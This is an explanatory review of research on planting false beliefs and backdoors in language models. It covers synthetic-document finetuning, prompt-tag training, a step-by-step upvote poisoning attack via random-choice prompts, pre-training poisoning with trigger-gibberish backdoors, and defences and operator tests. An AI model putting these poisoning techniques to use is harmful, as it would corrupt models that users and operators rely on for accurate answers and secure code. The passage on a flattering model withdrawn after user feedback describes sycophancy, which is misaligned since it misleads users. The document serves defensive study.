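For each fact, the researchers began with a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. A single false sentence about gravity leaves open questions such as whether the year would change length, and a model that answers them with ordinary physics will contradict the claim. A universe context supplies the answers in advance, and each detail gives the model another way to reach the claim and a reason to stick to it. For example, the context for the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci numbers includes a discoverer, a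 study of 14 million trades, a mechanism in the brain and a hedge fund that profits from the effect.

They then compared three methods:

1. Prompting leaves the weights alone. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions at the top of the context), each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
2. Direct weight editing, with a method called AlphaEdit, changes particular weights to replace one association with another, such as 350 °F with 450 °F.
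3. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. A model planned the types of document, wrote news articles, textbook pages and papers, and revised them. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

When a false claim was put in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks such as writing code and making estimates, unless the claim was egregious. But it often gave up these claims when told to scrutinise its answers or when a second model argued against them. Direct editing mostly failed because it could change one association but not make a whole story consistent.

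Claims taught through document training spread and lasted. In debate, the trained models often defended them using details from the universe context. Longer reasoning barely helped. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Larger models took up the claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

It was easier to get models to reject egregious claims. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it.

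The ordinary probe could not distinguish playing along from lasting belief, because it classified most claims introduced by prompts as true even though the model abandoned them when challenged. An operator with access to a model's activations should therefore still run the behavioural tests.

In the main experiment, half the fine-tuning documents were poisoned, far more than an ordinary user could supply. Models usually began to believe the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Writing all 40,000 documents cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model, so an attacker would find it much harder to get them into the training set than to pay for them.

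Slocum and colleagues' appendices also show that documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to a famous institution, an invented one or nobody made almost no difference. With the number of documents fixed, paraphrases of a single text were enough to change answers to direct questions, but the claim spread much further into related tasks when the documents were varied. An attacker who pastes the same sentence thousands of times may therefore get a model to do little more than recite it.

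Training on synthetic conversations worked about as well as training on documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, but less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's side. The common practice of training only on the assistant's side therefore gives some protection.

### Documents that admit they are false

Labelling material as false did little to stop a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make a model believe something false. In other versions, they listed exactly which parts were untrue or called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan". These labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked outright, the model easily recognised that the labelled documents were untrustworthy. But next-word training makes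 every later sentence of a document more likely, and nothing in the procedure reverses this for the sentences labelled false.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with the false facts, a statement that they were false, and an instruction to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer endorsed any class of claim. A similar instruction at the top of documents blocked the egregious claims but only weakened others. The results fit the researchers' guess that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it answers ordinary questions.

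This affects any operator whose users write fiction with the assistant. If the operator's software removes "imagine a world in which music ripens fruit" from a saved conversation but keeps the reply, the training example presents the fictional claim as fact. Keeping the instruction is probably safer, and leaving the conversation out of training is safer still. A disclaimer at the top of a collected web page protects much less, so a filter should not accept a page just because it has one.

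### Training a model to accept whatever a tag contains

Researchers who want a model to believe something false for an experiment have to train it on documents again for every new claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to do the training only once. They took documents about thousands of false facts and started each document with a special tag containing its false fact. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the documents but not the tags. They then put new false facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

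They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning, because a model that writes "the provided facts state" is following an instruction. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the original model's success rate was 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. The largest run used about a million documents, 100 for each fact. The same program generated the training and test facts. Rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets, at about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts.

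The researchers challenged each model by asking whether it was sure, and then telling it that authoritative references contradicted the false fact. The original model kept to the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47 per cent. Models trained on ordinary documents about one particular fact kept to it more often than either.

They used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of the model into the words they point towards. At each position, they counted how many of the ten most likely words were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar. When the original model reached the end of a tag containing a false fact, this count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. The tag-trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens found almost no sign that it registered the false facts as false. Slocum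 and colleagues' ordinary probe had rated prompted claims as true even in an untrained model. The two studies used different methods, models and prompts, and neither method directly detects lying.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for using the fact without citing the tag. This raised the scores, but they warn that the model may just have learned to stop mentioning its source. After tag training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the false fact in about 90 per cent of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20 per cent, so most of its apparent belief was obedience to the prompt.

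This method is a research tool, not a flaw found in a deployed model. It works only because the researchers retrained the model to trust the tag. An ordinary chatbot given the same tag is comparable to the original model, whose rate was 0.09. The researchers intend the method for safety tests, such as making a model believe that no one is testing it, but in their early trials it did not clearly beat putting the same text in an ordinary prompt.

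### Whether "belief" is the right word

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes the claim. Slocum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to credit a system with a belief when doing so helps predict its behavior. On this view, researchers can ask whether a model will tell a customer the wrong warranty period without first settling whether it has a mind.

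The word "belief" can still mislead. A person who used an inverse cube law in every calculation but called it false when shown it in print would puzzle us, and we might well say that the person had memorised a formula. The model trained on that law behaves this way. Calling it a believer or a non-believer hides the fact that it relies on the claim in calculations but not when asked to criticise a text. The tag-trained model is odd in another way, because its "belief" depends on a line in the prompt.

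Training a model on documents about a false claim may also make it readier to accept unfamiliar things in general, which a test of that claim alone would miss. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8 per cent that they were. Across 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 34 per cent, although these models recognised famous fictions such as Hogwarts nearly as well as the original did.

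In an incident report, for example, "belief" is a reasonable shorthand only if the writer also states which tests the claim passed.

### Testing one claim

The heater company from the earlier inventory can use the same ideas, without access to the model's activations, to find out whether its fine-tuned model has learned that the two-year warranty lasts ten years.

1. Write down beforehand which replies will count as "two years", which as "ten years" and which as unclear. Report the unclear ones instead of dropping them.
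2. Start each test in a new conversation, with memory and search off and no mention of the warranty in the assistant's instructions. Run every test on the previous checkpoint as well, for comparison.
3. Ask how long the warranty lasts, in several wordings. Then ask again with the false premise included ("since my warranty lasts ten years..."). The difference between the two results is a measure of playing along.
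4. Set tasks that depend on the warranty without mentioning its length. One is to draft a reply to a customer whose three-year-old heater has failed. Another is to estimate the number of free repairs a year if the company sells 1,000 heaters annually and 2 per cent of those under warranty fail each year. The answer is about 40 for a two-year warranty and 200 for a ten-year one.
5. Challenge any false answer twice, and ask the model to find the mistake in a paragraph that contains the claim. Then challenge a correct answer on another subject in the same way. If the model abandons both, it is giving way to pressure, and its retreat on the warranty proves little.
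6. Turn memory and search back on and repeat the direct question.

| Result | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer appears only when the user supplies the premise | The model is playing along | Improve how the assistant handles false premises, and keep those conversations out of training |
| It appears only with memory or search on | The claim is in stored text | Find and delete the note or post |
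| It appears in direct answers but not in tasks | The model has learned the wording and little else | Hold back the checkpoint and look for repeated training examples |
| It appears in tasks but gives way under challenge | The model has learned the claim shallowly | Hold back the checkpoint, since most customers will not argue |
| It appears in tasks and survives challenge | The model has learned the claim deeply | Go back to an older checkpoint and remove the examples before retraining |

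Running each question 20 times will catch a common error but can miss a rare one. If none of the 20 replies contains the false claim, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Sixty clean replies lower that upper limit to about 5 per cent. Any question that produces the false claim is worth keeping as a *canary question*, one with a known answer that staff put to each new checkpoint.

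## False facts taught through upvotes and downvotes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) used only prompts and ratings to teach a small model about an imaginary animal. People who rate a chatbot's replies do not write the text it trains on, and the paper lists the usual reasons for thinking that they can change its manner but not its facts: many honest raters should outvote a dishonest one, preference tuning seems to affect tone more than knowledge, and users can only rate replies that the model has already produced. The results are a good reason for caution about learning from ratings, although the model seldom volunteered what it had learned.

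### What a rating does to the weights

Preference tuning starts with two identical copies of a model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed while training adjusts the other. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, training keeps track of how much likelier the reply has become:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log( π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) )

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training answers *x* with *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the reference model. For every reply, *r* starts at 0 and rises or falls as training makes that reply more or less likely.

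A thumbs up or down is a verdict on a single reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such verdicts, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses it borrows. If *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = 1 − σ( *f* · β · [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀] )

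The function σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in *r*, and *z*₀ estimates how far the model's replies in general have drifted from the reference model's. If an upvoted reply becomes ten times as likely while *z*₀ stays at 0 and β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. For a downvoted reply, the loss falls when the reply becomes less likely.

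*z*₀ is meant to block crude solutions. If the model bluntly raises the score of an upvoted reply, *z*₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what specifically made the reply good. This probably gives little protection against a false fact, because a change confined to one imaginary animal would hardly affect the general drift.

Some services show two replies side by side and ask which is better. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from pairs like these. If the user preferred *y*_w (the winner) to *y*_l (the loser), the loss is

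loss = −log σ( β · *r*(*x*, *y*_w) − β · *r*(*x*, *y*_l) )

DPO training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Older forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first train a *reward model*, which predicts people's ratings, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. KTO and DPO do not use a reward model.

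Neither loss depends on whether a reply is true. The only protection against an upvoted falsehood comes from the rest of the data and the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

### Why the attacker wants a coin flip

A user who wants to teach a model that a "wag" is a jungle animal has nothing to upvote, because the model almost never writes this by itself. Dictating the sentence, as Tay's users did, doesn't help much either. A model told to repeat a sentence is already nearly certain to write it, so an upvote can't make it much more likely.

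Hilel and colleagues found a way between the two. The user controls only the prompt and the rating, and the attack goes as follows:

1. The user gives the model two statements about a subject, one false and one ordinary, and asks it to choose between them at random.
2. The model replies with one of them.
3. The user upvotes the reply if it is the false statement. In some versions the user also downvotes the ordinary one.
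4. The operator mixes these ratings with other people's and runs preference tuning.
5. Someone else asks about the subject, with no random choice in the prompt.

The attack fails at step 5 unless the model applies what it learned in an odd context to a normal one. The researchers therefore want a prompt that resembles the later user's question. They also want the prompt to produce the false statement fairly often, but not every time.

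Some simple arithmetic shows why the odds matter. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the false statement, and suppose that only the two replies are possible. The user gets something to upvote in a share *p* of attempts. The effect of each upvote on the model's log-odds is proportional to 1 − *p*, because a reply that is already likely has less room to become likelier. So the

expected reinforcement per attempt ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)

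The product *p*(1 − *p*) is highest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001 or 0.999, and *p* is roughly 0.999 when someone dictates the sentence. On these figures, each attempt teaches about 250 times as much when *p* is 0.5 as it does at either extreme.

DPO gives the same expression through a different derivation. The model learns the false claim from a pair of replies only if exactly one of them is false, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) when the replies are independent.

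The formula counts attempts, not ratings. A user could ask a plain question thousands of times and upvote only the rare false replies. Each upvote would be about twice as strong as one given at even odds, but getting each one would take a thousand attempts on average, and the operator might notice. The coin flip makes the attack practical for one person with an ordinary account.

### How well it worked

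The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 (10 per cent) were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated replies that stood in for feedback from honest users. The researchers made one pass through the data, adjusting the weights about 60 times.

They then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one false and one ordinary, and counted a success whenever the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer.

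| Poisoned examples in training | Questions on which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Coin-flip prompts | 51% |
| Coin-flip prompts followed by a normal question, such as what a wag is | 65% |
| Normal questions with false replies written directly into the data | 97% |

The last row required access that no ordinary user has. The gap between 65 and 97 per cent is roughly what an attacker loses by not being able to write the training text. Appending a normal question recovers part of it, as the researchers expected. In the direct-access run, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so an operator who relied on such a test alone would have released the poisoned model.

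A second set of experiments used four false but plausible items of financial news, including a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. Hilel and colleagues trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and ordinary examples. Without any poison, the models preferred the false news about 34 per cent of the time, which the researchers attributed to the weakness of a model with 7 billion weights. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the preference for false news from 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised it from 32 to 73 per cent.

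Adding honest ratings helped surprisingly little. Poisoned examples fell from a third of the data to an eleventh, but the attack's effect fell by only 12 percentage points. However, the honest ratings in this test were an unusually weak defense. They covered unrelated subjects, so none contradicted the false news. Zephyr had also already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from the ordinary examples.

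### What honest votes on the same question would do

Ratings about other subjects do not tell the model anything about wags. Ratings on the same question are another matter, and the mathematics of DPO gives an idea of how much they would help. Rafailov and colleagues derive a formula for the model that DPO would produce if training ran to completion. Suppose raters compare two answers about a heater's warranty, "two years" (true) and "ten years" (false), and a share *q* of them choose the false one. Then

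odds of the false answer after training = odds before × ( *q* / (1 − *q*) )^(1/β)

In one example, β is 0.1 and the model is initially 1,000 times as likely to give the true answer as the false one. If 60 per cent of the votes are dishonest, the trained model gives the false answer only about 5 per cent of the time. At two-thirds, the two answers are about equally likely, and at 75 per cent the model gives the false one 98 per cent of the time. Attackers therefore need a large majority, and the more confident the model was to begin with, the larger that majority has to be. These figures are only a guide, because real training stops well before completion.

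If nobody else votes on the question, *q* is 1 and the formula sets no limit. This is true of questions about an imaginary animal and of most facts about small companies. An operator who wants to know how exposed a subject is should therefore count the honest ratings on that subject, which indicate exposure much better than the size of the whole dataset does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when votes are split, KTO in its standard form pushes the model towards the reply the majority prefers, even in cases where DPO would end up producing the minority's choice. They regard this as an advantage, since the majority is usually right, but it becomes a disadvantage if most of the people rating a reply are attackers.

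They also show that an example has little effect on KTO training once its *r* becomes extreme in either direction. This can screen out mislabelled ratings, because honest examples drive the mislabelled reply's *r* so far down that its upvote stops counting. But the *r* of a false claim about a wag starts at 0, where an example has its full effect, and nothing drives it down.

### Picking out a claim and volunteering it

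The two-answer test makes the attack look more powerful than it is. A model with no information about wags would favour the false answer about half the time, so a score of 51 per cent may mean only that training removed the model's original preference for the ordinary answer. The score also counts a false answer as a full success even if it is barely likelier than the true one. The researchers used one file of false statements for both training and testing, although they describe splitting their data, so some of the success may come from sentences the model had already seen in training.

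Later users will normally ask open questions that don't offer the false answer as a choice. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers tested this with questions such as "What is Wag?" and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Answers about invented entities and false news mostly reverted to what the model had known before. The share of replies judged poisoned was highest, at 16 per cent, when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Even that figure may be too high, because the judge could count a reply as poisoned for partly repeating the claim and showing subtler signs, such as unexplained negativity.

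This is very shallow learning by the standards of the belief tests described earlier. Models learned false claims much more deeply from Slocum and colleagues' varied documents, whereas a coin-flip prompt usually supplies one bare sentence at a time.

The training settings were also rather aggressive. The *learning rate* determines how far each adjustment moves the weights, and the two-answer experiments used a rate of 0.0001. Hilel and colleagues call this common for LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training a small set of added weights. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.000005 for KTO, including with LoRA, which is a twentieth of that rate. For the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues cut their rate to a fifth and made three passes through the data, because otherwise the model was liable to collapse. An operator with gentler settings might see a smaller effect than the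 published one. Checking this would take little computation, since each of these runs took less than an hour on one high-end chip.

### Insecure code

The same method can teach habits as well as facts. In one experiment, the attacker asked for a short program that contacts a financial website and had the model choose at random whether to leave out a standard security check. Without the check, an eavesdropper can impersonate the website. The attacker upvoted the insecure programs and downvoted the secure ones. After training on 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model preferred insecure code 53 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent before training. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift behaviour, but this experiment used 2,000.

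On the two-answer tests, then, insecure code needed more poison than the imaginary animal. In open-ended use it was the easier of the two to induce. This is probably because the model already knows how to write the program both ways, and the ratings only have to tip it from one familiar pattern to another. To answer an open question about a wag, it has to produce a fact that appears nowhere else in its training, against competition from everything it already associates with the word. (One ordinary answer in the experiment was that Wag is a dog-walking app.)

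If this explanation is right, a system is most vulnerable in its choices between things it already does. If a support assistant sometimes offers a refund and sometimes a repair, customer feedback would more easily push it towards refunds than teach it a new warranty period. This could happen without customers coordinating. In 2025, uncoordinated feedback from OpenAI's users helped make a model so flattering that the company withdrew it.

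### How far the result extends

According to the conference listing for the revised *LLM Hypnosis*, the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, so the vulnerability is not specific to one loss function. The paper calls DPO's results comparable to KTO's, but it reports rates of 11 and 5 per cent for DPO, far below those for KTO. The researchers kept the settings for the two methods as similar as they could, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the best settings for one often do not suit the other. The comparison therefore shows that DPO can be less vulnerable in one configuration, but not which method is safer in general.

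The experiments covered two invented animals, four news items and one security flaw, all on a single small model and none on a commercial service. The researchers contacted major providers about the problem and acknowledge that the providers may already have filters that stop it. A filter could look for the unusual request in each poisoned example, which asks the model to choose between two supplied statements.

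The biggest uncertainty is how the attack scales. In a service that trains on a million ratings, poisoning 10 per cent would take 100,000 ratings, which most individuals couldn't submit if each account were capped. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as some research on pre-training suggests, a few hundred might be enough. The news experiments offer some support for this, but they used at most 10,000 ordinary examples, which the poisoned ones easily overcame.

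### Earlier attacks and the access they assumed

Researchers had already poisoned the later stages of training, usually with more control over the data and for a different purpose. The table compares four studies by what the attacker supplies.

| Study | The attacker supplies | Share of the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2023 | Whole training examples, questions and answers alike | 100 examples, about 2% of 5,000 | The model misjudges text that mentions a chosen name |
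| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Prompts, and a choice between two of the model's replies | 0.5% to mislead the reward model, about 5% to change the chatbot | A secret word unlocks harmful replies |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Prompts only | 1%, from 10 users | Replies are more toxic when a chosen word appears |
| Hilel and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts, and thumbs up or down | 10% in the main test | The model prefers a false statement to an ordinary one |

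In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked models fine-tuned on examples that outsiders submit. They labelled negative sentences about James Bond as positive, and the trained model then misclassified nearly all negative text about Bond, even in tasks they had not poisoned. Larger models were more vulnerable. They also tried a version in which every label was correct, so that a person checking the examples would see nothing wrong. This attacker supplies training examples, as a dataset publisher does, and so has far more power than a user who upvotes or downvotes responses.

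In Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker is a paid annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful replies from 75 to 44 per cent when the word was present. Getting the behaviour into the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. The chatbot is trained on the reward model's scores for new replies, which the attacker has neither written nor rated, and a weak bias in those scores tends not to carry over to the chatbot.

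KTO and DPO have no reward model and so lack this obstacle, but the low DPO figures in *LLM Hypnosis* show that its absence does not by itself make an attack easy. The workshop paper *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* was an early examination of DPO, prompted by the suspicion that having no reward model makes it easier to poison.

An attacker who cannot rate replies may still have some influence. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, considered a service that takes prompts from its users, generates replies and scores them with its own reward model. They looked for prompts whose toxic replies the reward model mistakenly scored well. When 1 per cent of the prompts were of this kind, toxicity in the presence of a word chosen by the attacker rose by 27 to 227 per cent, depending on the model and the word. Ignoring user ratings would not prevent this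 attack, because the operator's own reward model scores the replies.

Other studies gave the attacker control of the preference data itself. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) planted favourable or unfavourable opinions about chosen people and organisations, and found favourable ones easier to teach. *PoisonBench* (2024) used the question "What do you think?" as its trigger, which an innocent user could easily type. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who reverse their rankings.

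Most of this work concerns triggers. *LLM Hypnosis* is closer to the problem of false facts because the later user asks a normal question, which may be one reason its attack needed a larger share of poisoned data. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a mathematical analysis found that attackers who add new preference data may need to add a great deal of it. Attackers who can reverse existing labels don't have to add data, but they need access to the stored dataset.

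### Defences for rating data

No one seems to have independently replicated *LLM Hypnosis* yet. Research on defences has progressed faster and mostly addresses attackers who reverse other people's ratings.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The operator first guesses *K*, the largest number of preference pairs that an attacker might have reversed, then calculates how far training would shift if each pair's label alone were wrong. In the simplified kind of model analysed in the paper, this shift depends only on how different the two replies are, so the operator can calculate it before training begins. The operator then discards the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify which ratings are bad.

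The attacker may have reversed other pairs, but each of those can do only limited damage, and the researchers prove a bound on the total. The drawback is that the discarded pairs are often honest and informative, since a model can learn a lot from comparing two very different replies. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the prompts. In the coin-flip attack, the pair's only vote is the dishonest one, so there is no honest vote to reverse.

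In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) prove that, for systems that learn continuously from comparisons, the total harm from reversed labels grows at most in proportion to their number. The guarantee again assumes a much simpler learner than a chatbot.

Another approach is to work out which raters deserve trust. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people replies from a stronger and a weaker model, and treats raters who usually prefer the stronger model's replies as attentive. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), from research on learning sequences of actions, gives each rater a trust value that can fall below zero. It reverses the votes of consistently contrary raters, which recovers useful information from saboteurs.

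Both methods should work well against careless people and indiscriminate vandals. They are less suited to the marketer or the customer with a broken heater, who has a reason to lie about only one product and whose record would therefore look excellent. An operator could calculate trust separately for each subject, but on most subjects people give too few ratings for the result to mean much.

An operator also cannot rely on keeping the new model close to the old one. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied training shared among many computers, some of which contributed malicious answers, and found that penalizing drift from the original model was not enough to stop the models on the other computers from learning those answers. This agrees with the earlier point about *z*₀, since learning one false fact changes the model very little.

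Until someone tests these defences against an attacker who writes the prompts, operators can measure their own exposure. The heater company could have staff produce coin-flip ratings for its test sentence about Gerald, the first heater, in a private copy of the system. It could then train separate test models with 50, 200 and 1,000 of these ratings added to its usual training data. Asking each model an open question and a two-answer question about the first heater would show how many ratings it takes before the name comes up unprompted. If 1,000 ratings have no effect on the open question, the company can reasonably worry more about the other ways false facts could reach its model.

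## False facts learned from repeated text

Ratings can only reward replies that a model already produces, but a web page can introduce a new claim, and its publisher can repeat the claim on a thousand other pages. If continual pre-training includes a page with the wrong opening date for a town's bridge, the model becomes more likely to give that date, even if nobody endorses it. The size of this effect depends largely on what else the training text contains about the bridge. Published percentages on this point are easy to misread because researchers divide by very different totals.

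### How one sentence shifts a fact

A language model computes its next-word probabilities from scores, one for each possible word. Suppose a training text reads "the fastest animal on land is the tiger". At the last word, training raises the score of "tiger" by η(1 − *p*(tiger)), where η is a small step size, and lowers the score of every other word by η times that word's probability. This is a simplification, because real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so each step also slightly changes the model's predictions in other sentences.

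To follow a fact through training, researchers compare the true answer *y*⁺ with one chosen false answer *y*⁻ to the same question *x*. The *log-likelihood difference* is

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

with natural logarithms. It is positive when the model favours the truth and negative when it favours the falsehood. If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.80 and "tiger" 0.05, the difference is log(0.80/0.05) = +2.77. If training changes these to 0.20 and 0.50, it is log(0.20/0.50) = −0.92.

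The measure can reveal damage before any answer changes. When the probability is 0.55 for "cheetah" and 0.30 for the false answer, the model still answers "cheetah", but the difference has fallen to +0.61. The measure has two weaknesses. It tends to give longer answers lower totals, because it adds the logarithms for each part of an answer, so a tester should choose two answers of similar length. It also ignores every other answer. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.02 and the falsehood 0.01 scores +0.69, although it would nearly always say something else.

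The rule for scores also shows why existing knowledge protects a model less than one might expect. Let *D* be the probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. A false sentence lowers ΔLL by η(1 + *D*), and a true sentence raises it by η(1 − *D*). If the model gives the true answer, "cheetah", a probability of 0.80 and the false answer 0.05, *D* is 0.75. A true sentence then has little effect because the model already predicts "cheetah", and it takes seven true sentences to offset one false one.

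If a share ρ of the statements about the animal is false, the two effects balance when

*D* = 1 − 2ρ

If one in ten statements is false, the model ends up giving the true answer a probability 80 percentage points higher than the false one, and if half are false, the two answers end up equally likely. In this simple account, the model's initial confidence affects how long the shift takes but not where it ends, though real training usually stops well before the shift is complete.

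### Fifty-two facts in *Layer of Truth*

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used ΔLL to track false facts during continual pre-training. They chose 52 stable facts, mostly general knowledge, and paired each with a plausible false version, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 78 as the atomic number of gold (it is 79). They presented both versions in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. Then they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mixtures of the two.

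| False share of the statements | False answers after training | Average score gap in the 3B model's last layers (true minus false) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for every level from half upwards, but the detailed results support that figure only at nine-tenths and above. About a quarter to a third of answers were unclear at every level, so the models mainly switched from true answers to false ones and did not just become less certain.

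These results are fairly close to what the simple rule predicts. At 10 per cent poisoning, the 3B model gave 8 per cent false answers, 64 per cent correct and 28 per cent unclear, so 11 per cent of its clear answers were false. The match may be partly luck, since the figures average over many different facts. An earlier abstract of the project, also called *Layer of Truth*, said that beliefs flip "with minimal poisoned exposure". The 5 to 9 per cent in the later version only weakly supports that claim, especially since small models get some general knowledge wrong anyway.

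The training text contained only true and false statements of these facts, so the percentages in the first column are shares of the statements about a fact, not of a whole training set. For the heater company, the equivalent figure is the false share of its warranty conversations. If an operator collects 10 million pages, 40 of them give an opening date for the bridge, and 36 of those dates are wrong, the false share is 90 per cent by this measure, but the pages with wrong dates are 0.00036 per cent of the collection.

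Training on such a narrow set of text also harmed the models in ways that an operator would probably notice. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell steeply, although scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness mostly stayed level. When Churina and colleagues asked late checkpoints to explain their false answers, some repeated themselves, in one case writing "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that overall performance did not degrade. An ordinary refresh would mix the false statements with a lot of other text, which should protect general abilities and make the false facts less conspicuous.

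Preferences often held steady for a long time and then flipped quickly. When training used only false text, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps of four short texts each, or roughly 77 texts per fact. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold. But the underlying change may also be gradual. An answer flips when ΔLL crosses zero, so even a steady change in ΔLL would look sudden in a count of flipped answers, and facts that appear in the same number of texts may cross at about the same time.

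### Late layers and partial repair

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 36 in the 3B model. Churina and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible answers. On the cheetah question, a poisoned model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28 and then strongly favoured "tiger". Across all 52 questions, however, the middle layers on average favoured neither answer, so the cheetah example does not show that poisoned models generally favour the true answer until the late layers. When at least half the statements were false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36.

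They also replaced a poisoned model's internal state at the end of a question with the state from a clean version, in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. This restored the true preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, and helped less where the false preference was stronger. The method helps to locate the change, but it is not much of a remedy, because an operator who had the clean model it requires could simply use that model instead.

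Early checkpoints gave fluent reasons for their errors, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons". The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned the false fact more deeply than a memorised phrase. But their prompt included the false answer and asked for the reasoning behind it, and models often answer as if a false premise were true. Questions in Russian are a better test, since the training text was in English. Answers to these also became less accurate, but they more often became vague than changed to the planted answer.

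### The number of false documents and their share

Poisoning a large model can take no more documents than poisoning a small one, even when they make up a much smaller share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger string and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a standard 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

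The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

None of this involved a false fact, and a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. So by the measure used in *Layer of Truth*, the poisoning ratio was effectively 100 per cent in every model, however much other text surrounded the 250 documents. Much the same is true of an invented animal such as the "wag", but thousands of other pages give the right answer about the cheetah. The result therefore does not show that 250 web pages can overturn a well-known fact.

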